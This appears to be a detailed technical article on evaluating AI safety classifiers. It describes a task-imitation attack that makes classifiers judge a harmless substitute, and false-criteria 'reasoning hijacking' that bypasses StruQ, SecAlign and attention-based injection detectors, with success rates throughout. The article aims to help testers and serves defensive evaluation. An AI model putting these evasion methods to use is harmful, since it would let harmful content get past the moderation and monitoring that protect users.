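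The last row helps distinguish two explanations. Its imitated instruction was the same sentence as the bare one, which should have helped the attack if Shieldstral had obeyed instructions in the content. Instead, the bypass rate fell slightly.

The imitated question matters because it turns a loose piece of text into a task, but the classifier also needed something harmless to judge. In a later run on 45 requests, Kanwat had the imitated task repeat the harmful request and ask something unrelated about it, and the classifier cleared at most 9% of them.

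The imitation did not have to match the developer's format exactly. Seven styles of label all worked, with bypass rates from 83% to 100%. According to *Shieldstral*, the model's developers varied the wording of instructions and questions during training, and how they separated prompts from responses, so that the model could handle whatever format a customer used. This training might also make it accept imitations more readily, though Kanwat did not test this.

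### Is the classifier judging the substitute?

Shieldstral might have cleared all 75 requests because it judged the wrong text, or because the extra structure confused it. To distinguish these explanations, Kanwat varied the harmfulness of the substitute, which is the text that the imitated task presents for judgment. If the classifier judges the substitute, a harmless one should produce a safe verdict and a harmful one an unsafe verdict. If the structure merely confuses the classifier, the substitute's harmfulness should make little difference.

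He took 40 substitutes whose scores ranged from 0.00 to 1.00 when Shieldstral judged them alone, and attached them to 150 flagged requests. Substitutes that scored below 0.1 cleared 98% of the requests, while those above 0.9 cleared none. To summarise the pattern he ranked the substitutes by their own score and again by their bypass rate, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, this is

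ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a substitute's two ranks and n is the number of substitutes. A value of −1 would mean that a more harmful substitute always had a lower bypass rate, and 0 that the two rankings had no consistent relationship. Kanwat measured −0.84, with a 95% interval from −0.93 to −0.67. He had predicted −0.8 or stronger, but a second set of items gave −0.78, so he describes the prediction as partly supported.

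Averaging the harmfulness of everything in the content can't fully explain the negative correlation. A classifier that did this would also produce a negative correlation, since harmless substitutes would lower the average. But harmless filler would lower it too, and adding filler of similar length cleared none of the 75 requests in the main test.

Scores do seem to blend the request and the added text to some extent, though. One substitute scored only 0.03 alone, but when Kanwat attached it to 39 requests, the median score was 0.71 and just 33% got through, so the original request was evidently still influencing the score. Position also matters, since only 15% of requests got through when Kanwat put the imitated task before the request, compared with 100% when it came after.

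### Results for five classifiers

Kanwat then adapted the attack to five classifiers and tested it on items from six public datasets. For the "fixed attack" column, he imitated each classifier's task in full and chose the attack before the final test. The last column shows the strongest of four attacks that use a harmful substitute. These attacks should fail if the classifier judges the substitute.

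| Classifier | Items flagged alone | Fixed attack | Strongest of 52 attacks | Harmful substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral 3B | 300 | 71.7% | 99.2% | 13.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 374 | 100% | 100% | 11.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 168 | 73.6% | 100% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 536 | 81.7% | 93.4% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 113 | 71.7% | 100% | 9.4% |

Shieldstral's rate under the fixed attack is lower than the 100% in the AdvBench test. The benchmark has more varied requests, draws its substitutes from a pool, and includes items that Shieldstral flagged with scores as low as 0.5.

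The explanation largely fails for ShieldGemma. One attack cleared 84.3% of the items ShieldGemma had flagged when the substitute text was harmful and 83.3% when it was harmless, so the verdict hardly depended on the substitute that the model was supposedly judging. Kanwat considers this closer to general evasion. A developer who assumed that ShieldGemma had the same fault as Shieldstral might fix the wrong problem.

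Llama Guard 3 fits the explanation only in part. Harmless filler alone changed its verdict to safe on 41.2% of the items it had flagged, so much of its weakness comes from giving too much weight to whatever comes last. An imitated task raises that rate by as much as 59 percentage points, and a harmful substitute stops most attacks, as the explanation predicts. But the standard prompt for Llama Guard 3, like Qwen3Guard's, has it assess only the last user message. If Llama Guard 3 treats the imitation as a new message, it is roughly following its developers' instructions.

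Qwen3Guard was harder to fool. In a trial on 40 items, 5 got past it when the added text imitated only the conversation under review, and all 40 did when the text imitated the entire task. Kanwat concludes that each classifier's input format determines what it accepts as a complete task, and therefore how much an attacker has to imitate.

Kanwat also looked for the mechanism inside Shieldstral with activation patching, which copies the model's internal values at a chosen position from one run into another to see whether the output changes. He paired each attacked input with a version that swapped the request and the substitute. Copying the values at the final position, from layer 20 of 26 onward, flipped at least 99% of verdicts, but this shows only that the model has computed the verdict by that point. Copying the values at the imitated labels flipped at most 3%. Those labels are identical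 in both versions, and he did not patch the request or the substitute, so the experiment neither supports nor refutes his explanation. The evidence for it comes entirely from how the classifier's verdicts change with its input.

The study is a preprint by one author. Four of the five classifiers have 3 billion parameters or fewer, and the most detailed experiments cover only Shieldstral and short English texts. Kanwat also measured only whether the attack changed the classifier's verdict. But he reports which of his predictions failed, and he has released the code and result files. He also released a Shieldstral add-on trained to resist the attack, though a search guided by the add-on's score can still defeat it. He notified the vendors of all five classifiers before publishing, and none had replied when he wrote the paper.

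### gpt-oss-safeguard and its role boundary

gpt-oss-safeguard is the only one of the five that reasons before its verdict, and it should have been the best protected. A role boundary separates its policy from the content. An imitated task with generic labels did poorly against it, clearing between 2% and 13% of flagged items. An imitation of its own message structure cleared 71.7%.

The role boundary keeps an attacker from editing the policy, but it doesn't specify which part of the user message the policy applies to. The imitation seems to exploit that gap.

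A smaller test on 30 AdvBench requests tried imitation and instructions separately. The imitated structure with a harmless substitute and no instruction got 93% of the requests labelled safe, but with a harmful substitute it got none. A plain statement that the content was safe also got none, and a direct order to return the safe label got 20% (95% interval 10% to 37%). Instructions therefore have some effect on this model, but much less than the imitation. The attack that reached 100% in the larger benchmark used both, so its result can't show how much each contributed.

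Kanwat's figures are based only on the verdicts. Someone repeating the test on gpt-oss-safeguard could also read its chains of thought to see which text they refer to. This would be a more direct check than any available for Shieldstral, though a chain of thought may not reveal everything that determined the verdict.

The technical report OpenAI released with the model, *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), already included a prompt-injection result. The 20-billion-parameter version scored 0.512 out of 1 at resisting user messages that try to override the system message, compared with 0.639 for the general model OpenAI derived it from.

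The safeguard models tend to score lower than their parent models in this group of tests, and OpenAI says more research is needed to explain why. The 120-billion-parameter version scored lower than its parent at withholding a forbidden phrase (0.807 versus 0.912) but much higher at keeping its system message secret (0.993 versus 0.832).

Kanwat's attack worked without any instructions, so a model could score 1.0 on OpenAI's prompt-injection test and still judge the wrong text.

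Ordinary jailbreak tests can miss the problem too. *CourtGuard* (2026) ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on nine sets of attacks and measured accuracy between 84% and 100%. Most jailbreaks are written for chat models, so their writers have no reason to imitate a classifier's input. A test suite for a classifier needs at least one attack built around that classifier's own format, run once with a harmless substitute and once with a harmful one.

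## Testing whether the verdict follows the written policy

A classifier can get most verdicts right without using the policy, because most policies ban the same things it learned to treat as harmful in training. A classifier that does this computes something close to P(y | c), the probability of verdict y given content c, when the developer expects P(y | p, c), which also depends on the policy p. The difference shows only when a policy departs from what the classifier learned in training, or when the developer changes the policy.

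*Case as Judge* (2026) describes 50,000 social media posts that expert moderators labelled under a policy on hostility between men and women. A later revision of the policy changed the labels of 10,000 of them. A classifier that still applied the old policy perfectly would score 80% under the new one, but it would be wrong on every post whose label had changed. Testers should therefore report accuracy on those posts separately.

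### Three changes to a three-rule policy

Other tests keep the content fixed and alter the policy on purpose. Suppose the forum has these rules, and permits anything they don't cover:

1. Do not offer cheats or explain how to use them.
2. Do not reveal a game's ending in a thread title.
3. Do not sell game accounts.

A member advertises a tool that lets players see through walls. The post breaks rule 1 and no other.

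| Policy the classifier receives | Correct verdict | Verdict if it relies only on the content |
|---|---|---|
| All three rules | Violation of rule 1 | Violation |
| No rules | No violation | Violation |
| Rules 2 and 3 only | No violation | Violation |
| All three rules in reverse order | Violation of the cheating rule, now listed third | Violation |

Removing the whole policy is the easiest test to pass, because a classifier may simply have learned to return "safe" when it is given no rules. Removing only the violated rule is harder, because the classifier is still given a list of rules and has to determine that none of them applies. Shuffling the rules checks whether the verdict depends on a rule's position in the list. A classifier that ignored the policy altogether would also pass the shuffling test, so consistent verdicts are evidence that it follows the policy only if it also passes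 the removal tests.

All three tests start from content that the classifier flags. The tester also needs content that only an unusual rule forbids, such as a title that gives away an ending, because a classifier that relies on its training would probably clear it even with rule 2 in place. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*. The strictest of their five policies bans any picture of a kiss, and the most permissive allows every image in the test.

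### Removing the violated rule

In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran the removal tests on Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to apply user-supplied policies. They tested Qwen3-4B with reasoning off and on. They appear to have used a version of DynaBench, a benchmark whose policies average 13.8 rules and have as many as 91.

Without any policy, all three labelled nearly everything safe and their F1 fell below 6%. They appeared to depend less on the rules when only the violated rule was removed. The verdict then correctly changed to safe in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% with reasoning switched on, and 36% for DynaGuard-8B. In the other 64% of cases, DynaGuard kept flagging content that none of the remaining rules prohibited. Since it clears almost everything when it has no rules, it seems to fall back on its training when given a list of rules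 that don't apply.

Li, Zhao and Xiao conclude that training DynaGuard on policies weakened an ability that general models keep. They compared DynaGuard-8B with Qwen3-4B, which has half as many parameters and differs in other ways, so their comparison can't establish this. A fair test would compare DynaGuard with its own base model.

They also don't say whether the percentages cover all violating items or only those the model flagged under the full policy. If the percentages cover all violating items, a model that misses many violations gets credit for "changing" verdicts that were safe from the start. A tester should count only the items flagged under the full policy, as with the bypass rate.

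### Shuffling the rules

For the shuffling test, Li, Zhao and Xiao used 2,000 examples from another benchmark, GuardSet-X, and also tested GuardReasoner-3B. They reordered each list of rules in several ways and counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy, other orders | Items with the same verdict in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6% | 72.8% | 79.6% |
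| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 77.3% | 77.7% | 89.1% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 74.2% | 86.7% |
| GuardReasoner-3B | 60.7% | 67.1% | 65.7% |

DynaGuard-8B had the highest accuracy in the original order, but it lost the most accuracy when the order changed and also did worst on the removal test. Choosing a classifier from the first column alone could therefore mislead. GuardReasoner's low consistency is less surprising, since its developers never trained it to read a list of rules.

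Li, Zhao and Xiao cite the large standard deviations of the consistency rates, between 31 and 47 points, as further evidence that verdicts flip arbitrarily. But when each item counts simply as consistent or not, the standard deviation follows directly from the rate q:

σ = √(q(1 − q))

For Qwen3-4B, q = 0.796 gives a standard deviation of 40.3 points, which matches the reported figure. The standard deviations therefore add no evidence beyond the rates.

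Reasoning helped Qwen3-4B on both tests, but it took about 39 times as long per item on GuardSet-X. The researchers turned off random sampling for these tests, so few of the changed verdicts should be due to chance. For a classifier that samples its chain of thought, the tester should also rerun the original order as a control.

### A correct citation with the wrong verdict

Li, Zhao and Xiao built their own classifier, LPG, to fix these faults. It reasons in a few steps, using internal values instead of written text, then returns a verdict and lists any violated rules by number. They trained it on freshly sampled and shuffled lists of rules so that it couldn't learn to rely on the rules' order.

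*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) repeats the removal test on LPG itself, using 182 items that LPG had flagged under the full policy. Removing the violated rule changed the verdict to safe in only 44.5% of cases. A harder version of the test replaced the rule with one permitting the same conduct, as if the forum's first rule now allowed members to offer cheats. LPG then changed its verdict in just 7.1% of cases.

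Yet LPG did well on the other checks. Its verdict stayed the same for 92.5% of items when the rules were reordered, and it wrongly cleared only 2.7% when irrelevant rules were added. When the list included the violated rule, LPG cited that rule's position correctly 91% to 95% of the time.

One untested explanation is that LPG matches the content to the rule on the same topic and treats that rule as a prohibition. Its training may have encouraged this. Li, Zhao and Xiao rewrote each harm category as a command for several of the datasets, and the example they give begins with "Do not", so LPG's training data may have included few rules that permit anything.

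Whatever the cause, a correct citation is weak evidence that the classifier applied the rule. OpenAI suggests asking gpt-oss-safeguard for rule numbers so that the model justifies its decision. Neither study tested gpt-oss-safeguard, so a developer who relies on its citations should run the replacement test on it.

### Judging the same image under different policies

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests policy changes in both directions, using images instead of text. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, pairs each of 265 images with an average of 7.55 sets of policies, for 2,000 cases in total. For example, a picture of someone in a bikini passes a lingerie shop's policy but fails a strict family site's policy.

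Three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows swimwear or a medical setting. Fixed rules then turned the majority answers into labels, so two labels for the same image can differ only because the policies differ.

Song and colleagues group cases that share an image and a risk category, then form every pair within a group whose correct verdicts differ. A model gets credit for a pair only if both of its verdicts are right. With G groups, the Policy Shift Score is

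PSS = (1/G) × Σ (pairs correct in group g / pairs in group g), summed over all groups g

A classifier that gives an image the same verdict under every policy scores zero. The table averages scores over two halves of the benchmark, one with policies like those in PolicyShiftGuard's training data and one with new policies. The first row shows calculated scores for a classifier that flags everything. These can be calculated because exactly half of the cases are violations.

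| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flags every image | 66.7% | 0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 48.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reasoning | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9% | 72.1% |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a version of GuardReasoner for images, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4, but it almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. A classifier that flagged every image would get a higher F1 than GuardReasoner-VL-3B, so the model's score is very weak evidence of how well it applies a policy.

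Reasoning raised the score of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 11 points but took about 110 times as long. Song and colleagues got the opposite result when they trained their own models. After the first stage of training, the 7-billion-parameter version that answered directly averaged an F1 of 72.9%, while the version that learned to reason first averaged 64.0%. Reasoning may therefore help a general model apply an unfamiliar policy but add little, or even do harm, once a model has been trained directly on that skill.

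The benchmark covers only images and structured policies that are mostly in English, so these scores can't be transferred to a text classifier, but the method can still be used to test one. For each of 50 posts, the forum could write one policy that bans it and one that allows it, then count the posts that the classifier judges correctly under both. *SingGuard* (2026) lists edits that produce such pairs of policies, including widening the scope, adding an exemption, changing the requirement about intent and changing the order of priority. A tester can make the same edits and work out the correct label again after each one, as SingGuard's developers did to create training data.

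The edits to the policy have to change the correct verdict. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that one model gave the same verdict on 95% of random posts, and another on 96%, however detailed the instructions were. This suggests that the verdicts are stable, but it's weak evidence that the models follow the policy, since most random posts probably break no version of it.

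### Applying several policies at once

A forum may want to check each post for cheating, harassment and spam in a single call. OpenAI measures this ability with multi-policy accuracy, which counts an item as correct only if the model's labels match the reference labels for every policy included. OpenAI reported a score of 46.3% for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b.

| Model | Multi-policy accuracy |
|---|---|
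| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal classifier) | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |

A model can score 46.3% and still get most of its individual verdicts right. If it judged each of k policies independently with accuracy a, its multi-policy accuracy would be a^k. A score of 46.3% would then mean about 86% accuracy per policy with five policies, or about 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it included, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on a single policy from the score.

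The clearest result is that gpt-oss-safeguard-120b scored 14 points higher than its parent model, gpt-oss-120b, so the additional training evidently helped with this task. OpenAI also says that both safeguard models outperform gpt-5-thinking, but the smaller one does so by only 0.4 points, and OpenAI doesn't report the number of test items or a confidence interval.

Multi-policy accuracy also doesn't show whether the model used the policies, because a model whose default verdicts happened to match all of them would score 100%. The score doesn't show which verdicts were wrong either. This matters because missing a threat harms a forum more than flagging a harmless post as spam.

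According to the user guide, adding policies causes "small but meaningful degradations in accuracy." A developer can measure the loss by running each policy alone and then all of them together on the same items. *SafePyramid* (2026), a benchmark with about six violated rules per case, similarly compares asking for all the violated rules at once with asking about one rule at a time. Asking about one rule at a time makes each judgment easier but requires more calls, a serious drawback for a model as slow as gpt-oss-safeguard.

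### When two trusted rules conflict

Sometimes the policy contradicts itself. Suppose the forum bans explanations of cheats but also tells members to describe a cheat in detail when they report one. A detailed report follows one rule and breaks the other. If the policy doesn't say which rule takes priority, neither verdict is an error, and an accuracy figure that includes such posts partly measures how the labeller resolved the conflict.

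There is little direct evidence on how reasoning-based classifiers handle conflicts of this kind. The nearest study, *Conflicts Make Large Reasoning Models Vulnerable to Attacks* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), measured how often general reasoning models gave harmful answers when a harmful request also set two values against each other or posed a dilemma. Across five benchmarks, the rate for one model, QwQ-32B, rose from 1.5–23.5% to 30.5–49.2%. When the researchers kept the format of the dilemma prompts but removed the conflict, the rate stayed below 20%. The effect was smaller for another model, and three models with extra safety training gave harmful answers at most 3% of the time.

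Those conflicts came from the person making the request, not from a developer's rules, and the rates count harmful answers. They are a reason to test conflicts between rules, but they don't predict how often a classifier's verdict will be wrong. (False rules that an attacker writes into the content call for a separate test.)

### Stating precedence, exceptions and a default

OpenAI advises developers to state which rule wins in a conflict and which violation is dominant when there are several. It also recommends sending ambiguous cases to a person and avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually". The forum could rewrite its rules on cheating like this:

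- A post that offers a cheat is a violation, even if it also reports a player.
- A post that explains how a cheat works is a violation, unless it reports a player or a bug to the moderators.
- If both rules apply, the rule on offers takes precedence.
- If it is unclear whether a report is genuine, return "review".
- Content that no rule covers is not a violation.

The exception applies only to explanations, so a seller can't escape the ban on offers by presenting an advertisement as a report. Song and colleagues write their policies similarly, each with a plain description and a logical rule that blocks an image if it contains a listed element and no exemption for that element applies. Under their strict family policy, an artistic or medical context "does NOT override" the bans.

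Song and colleagues' procedure treats any fact that the annotators can't settle as absent. This lets the image through if the uncertain fact is a banned element, but blocks it if the fact is an exemption. A developer should therefore choose a default for uncertain facts separately for each condition.

Even OpenAI's sample policy on spam has a gap. It defines severity levels 0, 2, 3 and 4, and tells the model to lower the severity by one level if a case is unclear. An unclear case at level 2 would drop to level 1, which the policy never defines. Level 2 counts as spam and level 0 doesn't, so the policy leaves open whether the post should be flagged.

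The wording of a single rule can matter just as much. Kazemi Rad and colleagues point out that a ban on attempting an operation and a ban on completing it lead to different verdicts on the same failed attempt. On the forum, a member who tries to sell a cheat and finds no buyer breaks a rule against offering cheats but not one against selling them.

OpenAI gives no measurements to support its drafting advice, so a developer can't assume that a sentence about precedence will work. To check, the forum can take posts to which two rules apply, swap which rule takes precedence in the policy, and count how often the verdict changes to match.

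## Testing whether false rules inside the content are adopted

The author of a post can write false rules into it, however carefully the policy is drafted. On the forum, the cheat seller could end his advertisement with a false note that only posts containing a download link count as cheat offers, and leave the link out. A classifier that applies the note as a rule will clear the advertisement. It should instead treat the note as part of the post and judge the whole post under the moderators' rules.

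Kang and colleagues ran attacks on Poly-Guard that included claims that the risk categories had changed. Their bypass rates combine several techniques, so they don't show how much the false rules contributed.

### Ordering a new task or redefining the old one

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) defines prompt injection as planting text that makes a model perform the attacker's task instead of the intended one. For example, an email might contain a command for a spam filter to ignore its instructions and print a particular label. The output could look like an ordinary verdict, even though the command conflicts with the developer's instructions.

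In *Reasoning Hijacking*, Liu, Tang and Tung (2026) study content that changes the criteria for a task but not the task itself. In their example, a spam email falsely claims that only emails with active links now count as spam. The filter still decides whether the email is spam, but clears it because it has no links.

They call the first kind of attack goal hijacking and the second reasoning hijacking. An attack counts as reasoning hijacking only if the developer's instruction stays the same, the added text doesn't command a label or a new task, and the verdict changes. The classifier still judges the right text but applies the wrong rule, whereas the imitated tasks that Kanwat tested lead a classifier to judge the wrong text.

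### Five models and three tasks

Liu and colleagues tested five general-purpose models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 27B and gpt-oss-20b. The models labelled 1,000 emails as spam or not, 1,000 Wikipedia comments as toxic or not, and 2,000 film reviews as positive or negative, with equal numbers of each label. None is a dedicated safety classifier, though OpenAI derived its safety classifier gpt-oss-safeguard-20b from gpt-oss-20b.

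After each item, the researchers inserted false criteria, presented as the official standard, and a short explanation of why the item failed them. The success rate is the share of originally correct verdicts that this text reversed. It counts both harmless items that the model began to flag and harmful items that it began to clear, so it isn't a bypass rate for harmful content alone.

For comparison, they ran six attacks that order the model to give a particular label. One combines several commands and formatting tricks. Another, called Topic Attack, uses a long invented conversation that gradually leads up to the order. They also tried warning the model in the trusted prompt that malicious users might try to change the instructions. The table gives success rates on Gemma.

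| Added text | Comments | Comments, with warning | Reviews | Reviews, with warning | Spam | Spam, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined commands | 100% | 25.6% | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 67.8% |
| Topic Attack | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 45.6% | 93.5% | 73.1% |
| False criteria with justification | 93.7% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 96.1% | 96.1% |

Without the warning, the false criteria were slightly less effective than the combined commands. The warning made the commands much less successful but had no effect on the false criteria. Commands can still be the greater threat to some models. On Qwen3-4B, Topic Attack succeeded every time, with or without the warning, while the false criteria succeeded 78% to 93% of the time without it.

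Resistance depended on the task as well as the model. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every model on at least one task, with at least one of the models used to write the false criteria. But gpt-oss-20b resisted unusually well on toxic comments, and Qwen3-30B did so on reviews. A developer who tested only one task could therefore pick a model that does badly on another.

The attacker doesn't need examples of the filter's real emails either. False criteria that Liu and colleagues based on invented emails succeeded against Gemma 97.9% of the time, compared with 96.1% for criteria based on real ones. Keeping past moderation decisions private would therefore probably give the forum little protection.

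### What the justification adds

The researchers also tested parts of the attack separately.

| Added text | Qwen3-4B, comments | Qwen3-4B, reviews | Qwen3-4B, spam | Gemma, comments | Gemma, reviews | Gemma, spam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two false criteria with justification | 89.9% | 78.2% | 92.7% | 93.7% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| Two random criteria with justification | 68.5% | 42.1% | 89.7% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 89.9% |
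| Two false criteria alone | 61.6% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 54.8% | 58.2% | 45.5% |

Against Qwen3-4B on toxic comments, the attack succeeded 61.6% of the time with the false criteria alone and 89.9% with the justification added. Across the six columns, the justification raised the success rate by 28 to 51 percentage points.

Some of the effect of the bare criteria may come from adding text. On Gemma's spam task, Liu and colleagues also tried 201 tokens of meaningless pseudo-Latin, which reversed 30.7% of the verdicts. The false criteria alone were much shorter and reversed 45.5%, only about 15 points more. Pseudo-Latin is a poor filler for this task because nonsensical text is a common sign of spam, so Gemma may have been right to flag some of the legitimate emails that contained it. The researchers report this control only for Gemma and spam, so it isn't clear how much of the 61.6% on Qwen3-4B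 comes from the added text.

The full attack can't be explained this way. Doubling the length of the filler left its success rate at about 30%, far below 96.1%.

Another possibility is that the models just copied the answer, since the full justification ends by stating the wrong label. This comes close to the kind of command that the definition of reasoning hijacking excludes. When the researchers removed the stated label, the success rate on Gemma's spam task fell only from 96.1% to 92.3%. The 92.3% is therefore the better measure of what false criteria can do. The shortened text still claimed official status for the criteria and said that the email failed one of them, and the experiment doesn't show which of these claims mattered more. (The justification also resembles a model's own reasoning, which requires a separate test.)

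The results with random criteria give some evidence that the models checked the item against the rules. The justification still claimed that the item failed the criteria, but this was sometimes untrue. If a model simply relied on that claim, random criteria should have worked just as well. On Qwen3-4B, they were 21 points less effective for comments and 36 for reviews, but only 3 for spam. Either the model checked emails less carefully, or most of them happened to fail the random criteria too.

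### Did the models still do the original task?

To check that Gemma still performed its assigned task, Liu and colleagues added a second instruction to the spam filter's trusted prompt and counted how often Gemma followed it. In separate tests, they asked Gemma to include a greeting and a farewell, to report details about the sender, to answer with 1 or 0, and to reply in JSON, a structured data format.

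| Extra instruction | Followed with no attack | Followed with false criteria | Highest rate under the six order-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting and farewell | 100% | 98% | 49% |
| Sender details | 69% | 76% | 11% |
| Answer with 1 or 0 | 100% | 98% | 49% |
| JSON | 100% | 98% | 49% |

When attacked with false criteria, Gemma followed three of the four instructions 98% of the time. It followed the fourth, to report the sender's details, less often, but still more often than it did without an attack.

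Defences that look for changed instructions can miss false criteria because the filter still classifies the email and answers in the format the developer asked for. Software that checks only for a valid verdict in the right format would accept the answer.

The test shows that Gemma kept following the trusted prompt in other respects, but it doesn't show why the verdict changed, since a model that copied a false label could also have put it in correct JSON. Liu and colleagues go further and say the test proves that the model's high-level intent was preserved.

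Gemma's written explanations are more direct evidence. In one published example, Gemma described a comment as highly offensive but labelled it non-toxic because the comment met neither of the two false criteria. Gemma identified what made the comment toxic but applied the wrong definition. This is only one example, which the researchers chose to illustrate the attack, but a tester can look for the same pattern in a reasoning-based classifier's chain of thought.

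### Results against StruQ and SecAlign

StruQ and SecAlign are defences that train a model to follow instructions only from the trusted part of its input. Liu and colleagues tested both against the false criteria and the six order-based attacks.

| Task | StruQ, false criteria | StruQ, best order-based attack | SecAlign, false criteria | SecAlign, best order-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 47.3% | 18.1% | 15.2% | 15.4% |
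| Reviews | 56.1% | 11.0% | 22.8% | 3.7% |
| Spam | 58.9% | 39.6% | 55.3% | 84.8% |

The false criteria worked far better against StruQ than any attack that used commands. A model trained to ignore commands in the content may still accept a statement about what counts as spam, because the statement isn't phrased as a command.

The results for SecAlign are less clear. The false criteria did better than the orders on reviews, about equally well on comments and much worse on spam. Averaged over the three tasks, they succeeded 31% of the time, compared with 35% for Topic Attack. Liu and colleagues describe a blind spot in both defences, but their evidence is much weaker for SecAlign. The false criteria succeeded only 15% of the time on toxic comments, even though SecAlign's training targets planted instructions.

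The comparison also lacks success rates for the same model without StruQ or SecAlign, so it can't show how much protection either defence added. Subtracting these figures from those for Qwen3-4B or Gemma wouldn't show this either, because those are different models. A developer who tests such a defence should run the same attack on the model before and after the training.

### Do easy tasks invite shortcuts?

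Liu and colleagues suggest that models solve easy tasks with shallow cues, which a false rule can readily replace. In support, they report that a model's accuracy without an attack correlated positively with its vulnerability to false criteria across 15 combinations of model and task (r = 0.616, p = 0.014).

Accuracy accounts for 38% of the variation in success rates (r²). If the 15 points were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.15 to 0.86. They aren't independent, because they come from only five models and three tasks, so the interval should probably be wider.

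A correlation could also arise without shortcuts, because a model that is good at applying written criteria may score well on ordinary items and also apply false criteria more consistently. The prompt for toxic comments defined "toxic" in one sentence, while the prompts for spam and reviews gave no criteria. On those two tasks, models may have adopted the false criteria because the developer had supplied none.

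A better test would hold the model and policy fixed and vary only the difficulty of the cases. Before the test, the forum's moderators could sort cheat offers into obvious and borderline cases, then add the same false rule to both. If the shortcut explanation is right, the bypass rate should be higher for the obvious cases. Separately, comparing a short policy with one that has full definitions would show whether a more complete policy makes the classifier less likely to adopt false rules.

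### The Focus Score as a detector

Liu and colleagues also tried *Attention Tracker* (2024), which detects injections using the model's attention heads. These components set how much weight each earlier token gets when the model computes the next step. The method selects heads that usually attend less to the trusted instruction when the content contains an injection. It averages their attention to the instruction into a Focus Score, and a low score suggests an attack.

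According to Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, the published code computes the score for each head h as

FS_h = A_h(I) / (A_h(I) + A_h(D))

where A_h(I) is the attention that the last input token pays to the instruction and A_h(D) is the attention it pays to the data, here the content under review.

False criteria lowered the Focus Score on all three tasks, though less than order-based attacks did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the score remains a reliable signal. They show the distributions only as a plot, without choosing a threshold or reporting how many attacks it would miss. They also didn't test an attacker trying to keep the score high.

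Jia and colleagues show why the threshold matters. On one benchmark of ordinary prompt injections, the detector had an AUC of 1.00, meaning it scored every attack as more suspicious than every clean item. It still missed 69% of attacks because their scores fell on the clean side of the threshold. False criteria could make the threshold harder to set because attacks that use them score closer to clean content.

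Jia and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker, but again with ordinary prompt injections. They used a gradient-based search to find wording that evaded the detector and still made the model perform the planted task. On one benchmark, the detector's miss rate rose from zero to between 66% and 96%, depending on how much of the planted text the search could change. On the other, it rose from 69% to 100%. Every attack that evaded the detector also made the model perform the planted task, although the tests used only 50 and 25 items and a single small model. There is no similar result for false criteria, and no good reason to assume the detector would do better against them.

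Gupta and Tembey (October 2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five detection methods on newer Qwen and Gemma models, with planted instructions that the attackers had not adapted to the detectors. *Attention Tracker* was the best of the five at separating successful injections from harmless text, with AUCs of 0.949 and 0.887. Its AUCs were only 0.691 and 0.636 for injections that the model had resisted. The score therefore seems to reflect whether planted text influences the model more than whether such text is present, which would be useful for catching false rules that the model adopts.

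The detector's accuracy also depends on the length and structure of the content. Kawasaki and Lee measured an average AUC of 0.97 on short texts but 0.57, close to chance, on long tool outputs from AI agents. The second figure comes from only 51 samples. On those samples, about 42% of the attention heads in one model attended more to the instruction during an attack, while the method relies on them attending less. A forum with short posts may avoid this problem, but a developer who screens long documents would have to test the detector on them.

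The detector needs the model's attention values, so only an operator who can run the model and read those values can use it, as is possible with gpt-oss-safeguard. But the score comes from the last token of the input, before the model has written any reasoning, so it might miss cases where a reasoning-based classifier returns to the false rule only later in its chain of thought.

### Moving the same rule between policy and content

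None of these results gives a bypass rate for a dedicated safety classifier with a full written policy. Such a classifier may resist false rules better, because the policy already defines the violation, or worse, because its developers trained it to apply whatever rules it receives. Finding out requires testing the classifier itself.

A classifier might also resist a false rule in a post only because it ignores permissions wherever they appear, including in the real policy. LPG, the classifier that cited rules accurately, may have this flaw, since it usually kept its verdict even when the real policy permitted the conduct.

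To tell the difference, the forum can write one rule and put it in different places. Suppose the forum takes cheat offers that have no download link and that the classifier flags under the normal policy.

| Version | Correct verdict | Possible cause of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Policy limits violations to posts with a link | No violation | The classifier doesn't follow the policy |
| Post claims the same limit | Violation | The classifier takes rules from the content |
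| Post claims a limit that its offer still meets | Violation | The added text has an effect even when the false rule wouldn't clear the post |
| Post contains ordinary filler of the same length | Violation | Any added text can change the verdict |

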